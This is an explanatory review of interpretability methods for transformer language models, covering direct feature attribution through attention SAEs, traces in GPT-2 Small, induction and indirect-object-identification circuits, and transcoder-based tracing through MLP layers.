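Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use model weights to interpret SAE features in two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Multiplying the encoder vector by the token embeddings shows which input tokens should activate the feature. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix shows which next tokens the feature makes more likely.

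They also multiply the decoder vector by the query and key matrices of each head in the next attention layer. This gives the feature's addition to a query, q_i^h, and to a key, k_i^h. The score

q_i^h · k_j^h / √d_head

then estimates how strongly feature i at a destination makes head h attend to a position where feature j is active. Plain DFA has nothing comparable, because it takes the attention pattern as given.

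Liu and Deng tested these predictions by removing features and measuring the change in attention. They compared each feature with a control feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of matched length, but that they hadn't picked out from the weights. For features predicted to focus a query on a few targets, the effect was larger than the control's in 93% to 100% of pairs. For features predicted to attract attention from many queries, it was larger in 88% to 98% of pairs. They ran the tests on the prompts where each feature is most active, so the effects on ordinary text may be smaller.

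A weight-based score describes what a feature could do on some prompt, whereas DFA describes what it did on a particular prompt. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) draws the same distinction for entire models. Its map shows every channel between heads and neurons that the weights permit, but an attribution graph shows the channels the model uses on a single prompt. The map needs no SAE, so it has no error terms. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two approaches. It breaks the weight matrices themselves into components, then calculates how much a component of a head's value matrix at one token contributes, on a given prompt, to a component of the same head's output matrix at another token.

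### Two traces in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues built Circuit Explorer, a web tool that runs RDFA on GPT-2 Small for any prompt. The user picks an active feature, sees the contributions at each stage, and clicks the one to open next. To see what a feature responds to, users can browse each layer's features in Neuronpedia's *Attention SAE Research Paper* collection. The paper includes two traces made with the tool.

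The shorter trace starts from the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She". At the final token, layer 3 attention feature 15566, which generally responds to female pronouns, fires. GPT-2 splits "Amanda" into two tokens, and DFA by source position points to the second, "anda".

Four residual features stand out at that position. One responds most strongly to names ending in "anda", mostly women's names such as Miranda, Yolanda and Wanda. Another responds to the last token of female first names that span several tokens. A third responds specifically to "Amanda" and raises the scores of surnames that go with it. The fourth raises the scores of common surnames after certain common names. The team based these descriptions on a quick look at each feature and noted that confirming them would take more work.

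The trace ends after one round. It gives a plausible account of what moved from "anda" to "She", namely information that the name is Amanda and probably a woman's. It doesn't explain why the feature fires at "She" in particular. The vector at "anda" is the same whichever later token attends to it, so if "anda" contributes more at "She" than at "photographer", the whole difference comes from the attention weights, which RDFA treats as constants.

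The longer trace starts from "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", a prompt that Conmy and colleagues had analysed in earlier work on finding circuits automatically. GPT-2 Small correctly predicts a male pronoun next. Among the attention features active at the end of the prompt is number 14709 in layer 10, which raises the scores of "he" and "his". DFA by source position gives the following contributions:

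| Start-of-text marker | So | Dave | is | a | really | good | friend | isn | 't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The largest contribution, 0.52, comes from the token "is", as the team expected from the earlier analysis of the prompt. When they broke this contribution down, the largest single part was the residual SAE's error term, at 0.13, so a quarter of the contribution isn't attributed to any feature. The rest is divided into many small parts. The largest of these are feature 1719 (0.07), which responds to words like "is" and "was", and feature 8758 (0.06), which responds to tokens that follow names.

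The layer 5 MLP contributed the most to feature 8758, the one the team chose, at about 3.1 in the feature's own units. Layer 2 attention contributed about 2.6 and layer 3 attention about 2.2. RDFA can't continue through an MLP, so the team traced layer 2 attention instead. More than half of its 2.6 came from a constant bias and another error term. Among its features, 13775 contributed the most. It fires on the token right after "Dave" in phrases like "rock star Dave Grohl", and its decoder weights are spread over several heads, with 18% on head 2, 17% on head 4 and 14% on head 9.

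Kissane and colleagues conclude that the model routes information about "Dave" through "is" to the end of the prompt. The source contributions support this, but the route's share is small. They sum to 0.56, of which feature 8758 accounts for 0.06. The direct contribution from "Dave" is nearly twice as large, at 0.11. The contribution from "friend" is 0.31, but Kissane and colleagues don't report tracing it further.

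It's also unclear whether this path could carry the information that Dave is male. Feature 8758 passes on only one number, its activation. If it fires equally after men's and women's names, the path through it can't favour "he" over "she", even though the path includes a "Dave" feature. Comparing the activation of feature 8758 after "Dave" and after a woman's name would help to settle this.

At each stage of the trace, the team chose which attention feature to explain, which source token to examine, which residual feature to follow, or which component to split. They twice skipped the largest entry, first the error term and then the MLP, because RDFA can't trace further through either. These choices were reasonable, but someone else using the same tool could have followed "friend" instead and reached a different explanation of the same prompt. The paper presents both traces as examples of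 the method and doesn't test them by removing the features they pass through.

### Reading the numbers

The contributions from heads and source tokens add up to w_i · z_cat, but the feature's pre-activation also includes the encoder's bias, b_i, which Kissane and colleagues leave out of their formulas for brevity. Because of the bias, a contribution's share of this sum can be much smaller than its effect on the activation. Suppose the bias is −1 and the contributions total 1.5, so the activation is 0.5. A head that contributes 0.5 accounts for a third of the total, but removing its contribution while holding everything else fixed reduces the activation to zero.

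LayerNorm's β and the value biases contribute the same part of a head's output on every prompt. When we split the output by source position, each token receives a share of this constant part in proportion to its attention weight. A token can then get credit just because the head attended to it, whatever the token is. Listing the constant part as a separate entry avoids this.

Each contribution also depends on a baseline, which in DFA is zero. A contribution of 0.52 from "is" means that the pre-activation would be 0.52 lower if the value vectors at "is" were replaced by zeros and the attention weights stayed the same. This never happens in normal use, because heads that attended less to "is" would have to attend more to other tokens.

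The ranking of heads depends on the baseline we choose, and DFA's zero baseline matters most for contributions that hardly vary. Suppose one head contributes 2 to a feature on every text, while another contributes 1 on this prompt and nothing on most others. DFA ranks the first head higher, although the second explains why the feature fired here. We can correct for this by subtracting each head's average contribution over many texts, or its contribution on a matched prompt. For example, if we replaced "Dave" with "Susan" and subtracted, the contributions that are the same for both names would cancel, leaving those that depend on the name.

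Positive and negative contributions can cancel, which makes percentages misleading, so it's safer to report the signed numbers. In the Dave trace, the positive contributions add up to 0.94 and the negative ones to −0.38, for a net total of 0.56. "Is" supplies 93% of the net total but only 55% of the positive total, and "is" and "friend" together supply 148% of the net total.

Cancellation can also mislead the analyst. If one head contributes +1.0 from a token and another contributes −0.9, the token's total is only 0.1, and an analyst who examines only tokens with large totals will overlook it. The full grid of heads and source tokens shows both contributions. The procedure also follows one entry at a time, so it can miss many small contributions that together matter more than the largest one.

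DFA splits the pre-activation rather than the activation because the ReLU between them isn't linear. If two heads contribute 1 and −2 and there is no bias, their contributions add up to the pre-activation, −1, but not to the activation, 0. When a feature fires, the two values are equal, so the choice makes no difference. When it doesn't fire, splitting the pre-activation still shows which heads or tokens kept it below zero. This allows the comparison with "Susan" even if the "he" feature doesn't fire on that prompt.

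### Why the trace stops at MLP layers

RDFA can calculate how much an MLP layer contributed to a residual feature, because the MLP's output is one of the terms in the residual stream. It can't divide that contribution among the MLP's inputs, because MLP neurons are nonlinear and the effect of one input depends on the others.

For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b come from two upstream features and both equal 1. The neuron's output is 1, and removing either input would reduce it to 0. Each input therefore seems to account for the whole output, so their separate effects add up to 2. GPT-2's neurons use a smoother function than ReLU, but the same problem arises.

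An SAE trained on the MLP's output can identify the features that the MLP wrote, but their activations still depend on the neurons' nonlinear outputs, so they can't be divided linearly among the MLP's inputs. Researchers can change those inputs and measure what happens, but the measured effects generally won't add up to the feature's activation. They can also replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict the MLP's output from its input.

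Circuit Explorer treats every MLP output as an endpoint. Half of GPT-2 Small's layers are MLP layers, so many traces end early. The team's condition for using RDFA is that MLP layers contribute little to the behaviour being studied. The Dave trace doesn't clearly meet this condition, because the layer 5 MLP was the largest contributor to the one residual feature that the team followed.

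## What has tracing shown about particular features?

Kissane and colleagues did not test the "Amanda" and "Dave" traces, but they did test other explanations in the same project. In most of these case studies, they used attribution to form a hypothesis about what a feature or head does, then checked it with ablation, patching or specially written prompts.

### An induction feature in a two-layer model

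The most thoroughly studied feature is "'board' is next by induction". It comes from GELU-2L, a two-layer model that Neel Nanda made for interpretability research. The SAE has 16,384 features and covers the second attention layer (layer 1), which has eight heads.

If the label is right, the feature should fire when a token appears again and "board" followed it the first time. The team wrote a simple program to flag such cases in ordinary text. Nearly all strong activations fell on flagged cases, but there were many false alarms among the weak ones, some of them near-matches that the program was too crude to recognise. Over a million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the program's yes-or-no flag was 0.50. The feature failed to fire on 68 flagged cases. The team read them all and judged that "board" wasn't a sensible next word in any, often because a stronger repetition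 pointed to some other token.

Two simpler labels would also fit many of these examples, but tests counted against both. The first is that the feature responds to induction in general, whatever the next token is. On a repeated random sequence of tokens, however, it fired only where "board" came next. The second is that the feature fires whenever the model expects "board". In a sentence about a student running her fingernails down "a chalk", the model confidently predicted "board", but the feature did not fire. It did fire when "chalk board" was added earlier in the sentence.

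The team then applied DFA by head to the feature's activations over 10 million tokens and found that head 1.6 explained 94% of the variance. They calculated this figure by squaring every head's contributions and taking head 1.6's share of the total. Squaring favours large contributions, so the figure overstates how much of the activation the head supplies. For example, if one head contributes 4 and another 1, the first supplies 80% of the sum but 94% of the sum of squares. Even so, head 1.6 clearly dominates. Its attention patterns on repeated random tokens confirm that it is also an induction head.

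DFA by source position then showed that "board" source tokens explained most of the variance, and over 99.9% of it for activations above 5. So the head copies "board" from its earlier occurrence, as an induction head should.

These attributions don't explain how head 1.6 finds the right "board". The team used patching to find out. They took a prompt containing "motherboard" and a later "mother", and removed the repetition by changing the first "mother" to "chalk". Then they swapped activations between the runs on the two prompts, in both directions, and observed the effect on the feature. The output of head 0.2 at the first "board" was necessary for the feature. Head 0.2 is a previous-token head, so it can record at "board" that the preceding token was "mother". DFA doesn't count that record's role in attracting head 1.6's attention, even when the record is necessary.

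Ablation also confirmed the feature's effect on the output. When the team removed the feature wherever it fired, 82% of the total increase in the model's prediction error was on tokens where "board" was the correct next token. Most of this effect reaches the output directly. Removing only the part that passes through the last MLP layer increased the error less, and only 55% of that increase was on tokens where "board" was correct.

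### Features that track a question or a topic

Induction features fire at single tokens, but other features stay active over a stretch of text. One feature in the same layer fires in questions that start with "Which" and raises the score of the question mark. Three heads each explain more than 10% of the variance in its activation, though none dominates, and all three mainly move information from "Which". Across all heads, "Which" tokens explain more than half of the variance, and over 95% for activations above 2.

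To trace the feature further back, the team changed a prompt so that the feature no longer fired, then patched the outputs of layer 0. The MLP layer's output mattered much more than the attention layer's, especially at "Which", the source token that attribution had identified. Using another SAE, trained on that MLP's output, they found one feature that stood out under patching. It appears to respond to the word "Which" itself.

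It's unclear whether the three heads do the same job. In one example with two "Which" questions, head 1.7 attended mostly to the more recent "Which" and head 1.3 attended about equally to both. The heads might jointly build one feature, or each might have its own slightly different feature and the SAE merged them. Attention superposition is the idea that a model spreads one function over several heads, each of which also does other things. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) suspect that this happens but say there is no confirmed example in a real large language model.

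A third feature fires in texts about pets, often throughout almost the entire text, and raises the scores of words such as "dog". One head can build a feature like this by attending to earlier words about pets. Source tokens on a handmade list of such words explained over 90% of the variance for activations above 2. This explanation is plausible, but the paper supports it with attributions and weights and reports no ablation of the feature.

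### Searching for induction features automatically

To find out how many features resemble the "board" feature, Kissane and colleagues searched the same SAE for features in which head 1.6 had a weight-based share of at least 60%. They found 586 candidates.

They then tested each candidate on 200 sampled texts containing the next token whose score it raises the most, such as "board". A feature should not fire the first time a word precedes "board", but it should fire when the same word precedes "board" again. A candidate passed if it did this more than 60% of the time. Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed (77%). For comparison, they tested 500 features with a share below 10% for head 1.6, and 3 passed.

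The behavioural test doesn't use the decoder weights that picked out the candidates, so their agreement is good evidence that the weight-based share can find real induction features. It took an ablation to show that head 1.6 makes these features fire. When the team replaced the head's output with its average, 443 of the 450 features turned off.

Head 1.6 is a clear induction head, but it also does something else. On tokens where a feature for variable names in code was active, ablating head 1.6 raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 0.26 to 0.77, while ablating a control head, 1.0, left the loss at 0.26. The variable-name feature isn't an induction feature by the team's test.

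In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) repeated the search in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, where the induction head is 6.9. They used a slightly lower threshold of 50%, which 117 of 158 candidates and none of the controls passed.

The induction features, with one feature per next token, make up about 5% of the live features in the two-layer model's SAE, yet they cover only a few hundred of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Luger and colleagues question whether these should count as separate features. An SAE feature writes in a single direction, but a copying head can write a different direction for every token it copies. The SAE therefore has to split one general rule into many special cases.

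### What the heads of GPT-2 Small do

In GPT-2 Small, DFA helped distinguish similar-looking families of features. Induction features and duplicate-token features both fire when a token repeats, but the contributions to an induction feature come mainly from the token after the earlier occurrence, while those to a duplicate-token feature come from the earlier occurrence itself.

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* describes several other families of features. Successor features, in layer 9, raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "17" after "15, 16". Name-mover features predict a name that has already appeared, and suppression features lower the score of a repeated word. The weight-based shares assign these features mostly to heads that other researchers had already linked to the same functions. This agreement is reassuring, though the team admits that these families were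 easier to spot because they knew what to look for. They also found an unexpected feature that completes phrases such as "two and a half". Recognising that phrase seems to require checking two conditions at once, which they would have expected an MLP layer to do.

For their survey of all 144 heads, Kissane and colleagues sorted the heads by how closely their top ten features were related:

| Top ten features | Heads | Share |
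|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| In two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

The 14 heads in the first row are candidates for having a single role. Head 8.1, for example, seems to copy prepositions, since all ten of its features trace back to an earlier preposition and raise that preposition's score. The classification depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of the text, but the topics are unrelated, so the annotator classed the head as varied. Someone else might reasonably say it has one role, tracking context.

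The survey also found that features in layers 0 to 3 mostly concern single words, word pairs and simple syntax. Features become more abstract up to about layer 9, where some heads specialise in particular concepts, and the last layer mostly handles grammatical adjustments. The labels agreed with known previous-token, duplicate-token, successor and induction heads, which makes them more credible because the annotator mostly didn't know which heads earlier studies had covered. However, only a few of the heads have had an independent causal test.

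### Two induction heads in the same layer

Language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing, and it has long been unclear why. GPT-2 Small has two of them in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues inspected the top features of each and noticed that the two heads differed in how much text had to repeat.

If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B, induction predicts that C comes next. Head 5.5 needs only B to match, which the team calls short-prefix induction. Head 5.1 performs induction mainly when at least two tokens match, here A and B, which the team calls long-prefix induction. The team found this difference by using DFA to identify the source token with the largest contribution, then comparing the words before it with the words where the feature fired. Both heads have a feature for "a hyphen is next by induction". In the top example for head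 5.1's feature, four tokens in a row matched, while most examples for head 5.5's feature had only one matching token.

In follow-up tests that didn't use SAEs, the team measured each head's induction score, which is its average attention to the token that induction would copy. On random repeated tokens, head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 to over 0.7 as the matching prefix grew from one token to two or more. Head 5.5's score was already about 0.7 with a one-token prefix.

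They also intervened on real text by collecting examples in which at least two tokens matched and replacing A with a random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it practically stopped doing induction. Head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

This is strong evidence that the two heads differ, and it partly answers the question about redundancy. But they differ in where they attend, which DFA treats as fixed. DFA still helped by showing which token each head had copied, so the researchers could look for a pattern in the surrounding text. Not every model has this division of labour, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier studied a two-layer model in which both induction heads did long-prefix induction.

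Induction heads also specialise in what they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level heads, which copy individual tokens, from concept-level heads, which copy whole words and other units of meaning, even when a unit spans several tokens. With the token-level heads ablated, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. Models use the concept-level heads for tasks such as translating words, and depend on the token-level heads to copy nonsense.

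### Indirect object identification

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model must complete a sentence such as "After John and Mary went shopping, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Researchers measure performance by the logit difference, which is the score of the correct name minus the score of the repeated one.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) had already traced how GPT-2 Small does this, head by head. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to.

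The S-inhibition heads carry, among other things, a signal about the position of the first "John". The study did not determine whether this signal encodes the name's absolute position in the text, its distance from the second "John", or something else.

Kissane and colleagues looked for the signal in the output of layer 5, which contains induction heads. They first wrote the layer's output at the second "John" as a sum of SAE features and an error term, then ablated the features one at a time. Hundreds of features fired on at least one of their 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when ablated. The same three stood out when they removed each feature only from the values that the S-inhibition heads read.

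Two of these features matter when the repeated name came before "and", as in "John and Mary", and the third matters when it came after "and", as in "Mary and John". The team examined the texts where each feature fires most strongly and the source tokens that DFA ranks highest. They concluded that the first two features mean roughly "this token appeared earlier, just before 'and'", and that the third means the same for a token just after "and". The positional signal might therefore simply be which side of "and" the name was on.

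All three features come mostly from head 5.5, measured by weight-based share. Analyzing heads alone would not have revealed the difference, because the same head does induction in both kinds of prompt. The mechanism is easier to imagine for "John and Mary", where an induction head at the second "John" attends to the token after the first "John", which is "and". In "Mary and John went", the token after the first "John" is "went", so earlier layers would have to bring the information about "and" to that position.

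To test the idea without SAEs, the team ran GPT-2 Small on altered prompts. They took the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name and inserted them into runs on the original prompts. The first set of altered prompts kept the repeated name on the same side of "and" but changed nearly everything else, with different names, extra text at the start, and more text between the name's two occurrences. The second set only replaced "and" with "alongside". The team scored the results on a scale where 100% means the logit difference is unchanged and 0% means it is as low as when these outputs are set to zero.

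| Change to the prompts | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| New names, all positions shifted, new distance between the two occurrences | 93% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | 43% |

The 93% result rules out absolute position and distance as the main signal. The 43% result counts against a more general code such as "this was the first name in the sentence", because replacing "and" doesn't change the order of the names. Five other replacements gave results between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus").

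Kissane and colleagues hypothesise that the signal depends only on the name's position relative to "and". This may be slightly too narrow, since "plus", which is close in meaning, preserved the most, and a similar feature they found in layer 3 also responds to "or". The signal may depend on which side of a joining word the name was on, with "and" the most common case. Replacing "and" with "including" also makes the sentence odd, which could itself lower the score.

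*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) studied the same task with SAE features at about the same time. Its features correspond closely to the known heads, including the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9. According to Kissane and colleagues, it also found features related to "and". Their own contribution was to test what those features do and to rule out the alternatives. (They also used the features to break down a name mover's attention scores, a calculation that frozen patterns leave out.)

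### Where the SAEs lose the task

The "and" finding comes from one part of the IOI circuit. Kissane and colleagues couldn't trace the whole circuit because their SAEs weren't good enough in every layer. They checked this by splicing in each SAE, replacing the attention layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction, without the error term, and running the rest of the model. The table compares the effect on the IOI task with the share of loss that each SAE recovers on ordinary text, relative to zeroing the layer's output.

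| Layer | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Logit difference on IOI with the SAE spliced in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Falls noticeably |
| 1 | 78% | About the same |
| 2 | 90% | About the same |
| 3 | 84% | About the same |
| 4 | 88% | About the same |
| 5 | 85% | About the same |
| 6 | 82% | About the same |
| 7 | 83% | Falls noticeably |
| 8 | 76% | Falls noticeably |
| 9 | 83% | Rises |
| 10 | 85% | Rises |
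| 11 | 89% | Rises |

The general score is a poor guide to whether an SAE preserves this task. The layer 0 SAE has the best score but fails to preserve the task, while the layer 1 SAE preserves it despite having nearly the worst score. One likely reason is that the score is relative to the damage done by zeroing the layer. If zeroing layer 0 does enormous damage, 1% of that damage can still be a lot. An average over ordinary text can also hide the loss of a few features that one task needs.

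The rise in layers 9 to 11 probably isn't an improvement, because the model's full set of next-token probabilities also changed a lot in these layers. The team suspects that the SAEs are missing features of heads that normally make the correct name less likely, but didn't investigate this.

The team then spliced in several SAEs at once, grouped by the layers that contain each type of head. The groups for previous-token heads (layers 2 and 4) and induction heads (layers 5 and 6) worked well. The groups for S-inhibition heads, name movers and duplicate-token heads (including layer 0) did not. One possible explanation is that middle layers use general features such as "this token is a duplicate", while late layers need a separate feature for each name. These name features would be numerous and rare, and so harder for an SAE to learn.

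Researchers should therefore check that the SAE works on the task being studied before relying on a trace through it. For example, the "he" feature in the Dave trace comes from layer 10, where the SAE distorts predictions on IOI. It may also distort predictions about pronouns, and the layer's 85% score on ordinary text is not enough to rule this out.

SAEs for attention layers have since improved. One persistent problem was dead features, which practically never fire and so waste space in the dictionary. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trace much of this problem to the shape of the data. They calculated how many dimensions the activations effectively use:

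effective rank = exp(−Σ_k p_k ln p_k)

Here p_k is the share of the total spread that lies along the k-th of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank ranges from 1, when all the spread lies in one direction, to the number of dimensions, when the spread is equal in every direction. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This difference held across several model families.

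An SAE normally starts training with random feature directions, so many of them point largely into dimensions that attention outputs hardly use. Wang and colleagues instead started all the features inside the dimensions where most of the activity lies. Together with a change of training algorithm, this cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1% in a million-feature SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, and it also improved reconstruction. A dictionary with more live features has more room for rare ones, such as those for individual names, but the splice-in test would have to be repeated to show that it preserves performance on tasks like IOI.

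### Heads and features in larger models

Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than GPT-2 Small. Those in early layers often copy literally, but those in middle layers match more loosely. In one poem, a head at the end of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream" because both words have an "ee" sound at the end of a line. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. An attribution through the OV circuit therefore looks the same as it would for literal induction, and the rhyme shows up only in the QK circuit.

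The researchers also found a head with three unrelated roles, which fits the GPT-2 Small survey. It links the two tokens of a year such as "1" and "776", links the pieces of long words, and attends from one line break to the previous one. Attributions for particular years paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it, which suggested that the head links the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. That rule turned out to be wrong when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, because the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

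*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* looked in Gemma 1 2B for circuits behind in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model answers "slow". The paper found features that detect, earlier in the prompt, that a task has been performed, and other features that make the model carry out the task. The causal links between these features run through MLP layers as well as attention layers, so DFA through attention alone could recover only part of the circuit.

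## How does the trace get through MLP layers?

Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, and each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own weighted sum of the residual stream. A feature in the layer's output usually depends on many of these neurons, so to trace it back through the layer, RDFA would have to divide the outputs of thousands of nonlinear functions among their inputs. Researchers trace features through the MLP either by approximating it as linear around its activations on the recorded prompt or by training a more interpretable network to replace it.

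### The MLP's local derivative

The slope is the cheaper option. Let f(x) be the pre-activation of a feature in the MLP's output when the MLP receives the input x, and let x₀ be the input on the recorded prompt. For a small change Δ in the input,

f(x₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x₀) + g · Δ

where g is the gradient of f at x₀. The gradient has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so we can use it like an encoder vector and take its dot product with the output of each earlier component. This takes one backward pass (the calculation that finds gradients by working from the output back to the input) and no training.

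When a and b both equal 1, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) from the earlier example has a slope of 1 with respect to each input. So a and b contribute 1 each, the constant contributes −1, and the total is the correct output of 1. Removing only a lowers the output by 1, as the slope predicts. Removing both inputs also lowers it by only 1, from 1 to 0, although the slopes predict a drop of 2. On a prompt where a and b are both 0.4, the neuron is off and its slope is zero, so each input contributes 0. The connection from a to the output therefore has a weight of 1 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

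In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) object mainly to this dependence on the prompt. Suppose a gradient shows that a feature for Polish surnames helped to activate a later feature on one prompt. We still don't know whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without any effect. Averaging over many prompts gives a more general answer but loses what happened on each one.

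### Replacing the MLP with a transcoder

A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training a transcoder uses the same two penalties as training an SAE, but the error is measured against the true MLP output. Dunefsky and colleagues gave each transcoder 32 times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, or 24,576 features in GPT-2 Small.

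A transcoder contains a ReLU, just as the neuron in the example did. Ge, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that the trace can continue through a transcoder because its features are sparse. Only a few features fire at each token, and a person can often say what each one responds to, so it is reasonable to stop the trace at a feature and restart it from that feature's pre-activation. The ReLU is then inside a unit that we can label. If the transcoder has learned a feature for "a and b are both present", we first measure how much that feature contributed, then split its pre-activation between a and b.

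For two transcoder features at the same token, the contribution of the earlier feature i to the later feature j is

z_i × (d_i · w_j)

where d_i is the decoder vector of feature i and w_j is the encoder vector of feature j. The activation z_i depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the weights, so it is the same everywhere (apart from the LayerNorm scale, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as a constant). A gradient through the original MLP offers no such separation.

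If the features are at different tokens, an attention head has to carry the information between them. With the attention pattern frozen, the contribution through head h from source S to destination D is

z_i × A^h(D,S) × (w_j · W_O^h W_V^h d_i)

One can read this from right to left as moving d_i forwards through the head, or from left to right as moving w_j backwards, which is what Dunefsky and colleagues do. Moving w_j backwards produces a new vector at the source token, which they treat as another feature vector and compare with everything that earlier components wrote there. At each step, their search extends every path backwards by one feature or head and keeps only the N paths with the largest attributions. It then merges the remaining paths into a graph, counting each shared segment only once.

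### Do transcoders cost anything compared with SAEs?

A transcoder would be a poor substitute for an SAE if its features were harder to understand or its predictions much less accurate. To compare how understandable the features were, Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder features with 50 random SAE features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, an open language model, and judged them without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. Among these, 6 transcoder features and 16 SAE features responded to particular tokens regardless of context.

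To compare accuracy, they replaced an MLP layer with each network in turn and measured how much the model's prediction error increased. At the same sparsity, transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs in all three models, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters. But they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a fairer comparison in an image-generating model, with the same architecture and training for both. Transcoders again matched or modestly outperformed SAEs in all six settings.

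Dunefsky and colleagues also tested whether the traces are informative by trying to explain features using only activations, circuits and weights, without seeing any text. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, the circuit led back through the current token to features whose weights matched semicolons, and through attention heads to features for an opening bracket, surnames and years. They guessed that the feature fires on semicolons inside citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The examples that activated it most included such semicolons. This is better evidence than a label chosen after looking at the examples, because the guess could have failed.

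A second case is the prompt "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a later year. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task. The transcoder trace was consistent with this, and showed that head 9.1 brings information about two-digit numbers to that layer's features. The researchers then kept only the layer's most variable transcoder features or neurons and set the rest to zero. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, much more than the same number of neurons did. However, performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added, and even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

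### Linear computation graphs

Ge and colleagues also use transcoders for the MLPs, but add SAEs for the token embeddings and attention outputs. Everything that writes to the residual stream is therefore a sum of features, a constant and an error. They call the result a linear computation graph. With attention patterns frozen, each active feature is a weighted sum of the features that feed directly into it. Effects over several steps needn't be linear, because a large enough change can switch off a feature along the way.

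Hierarchical attribution finds the part of the graph behind a given output. Suppose feature X sends 1 unit directly to the output and 2 units to feature Y, which passes on whatever it receives. Feature Z sends −1.9 units to Y, so Y contributes only 0.1, which is below the threshold for keeping a feature. Ordinary attribution, computed in one pass, still gives X a score of 3, including the 2 units that went through Y. Hierarchical attribution stops the backward pass at Y as soon as Y's score falls below the threshold, so X gets 1 and Z gets 0. On 20 prompts from the IOI task, graphs found this way recovered more of the output than graphs with the same number of features found by ordinary attribution.

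In the pruned graph, the output equals the sum of the attributions of the nodes that have no inputs, including biases. So one can tell how much of the output the graph accounts for without running the model again. Ge and colleagues see this as an advantage over ablation, where other heads sometimes compensate for the missing one. But the sum describes only the frozen model built from SAEs and transcoders, and compensation by other heads is part of how the original model behaves.

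One of their circuits shows how a trace can now pass through both an MLP and an attention layer. In the second attention layer of GPT-2 Small, they found a feature that fires inside square brackets. In text of the form "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", most of its activation comes from an opening-bracket feature in the first MLP layer, and head 1.1 carries an average of 83.8% of that contribution. A closing-bracket feature contributes negatively through the same head. At "3", after the inner pair has closed, the opening brackets contribute 314% of the feature's final activation, and negative contributions cancel the excess.

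### Cross-layer transcoders

The method that Ameisen and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku follows the same logic, with a different kind of transcoder. In an ordinary transcoder, a feature writes only to the output of its own MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

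ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

where a^{ℓ′} holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. (An activation here is the pre-activation if it exceeds a learned threshold, and zero otherwise.)

Ameisen and colleagues chose this design because models often repeat the same work over several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a path through seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features. The CLT needed only features from layer 1, because they could write to all the later layers directly. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it can also leave out steps that the model takes. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds of feature strengthened each other. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph shows the wrong mechanism.

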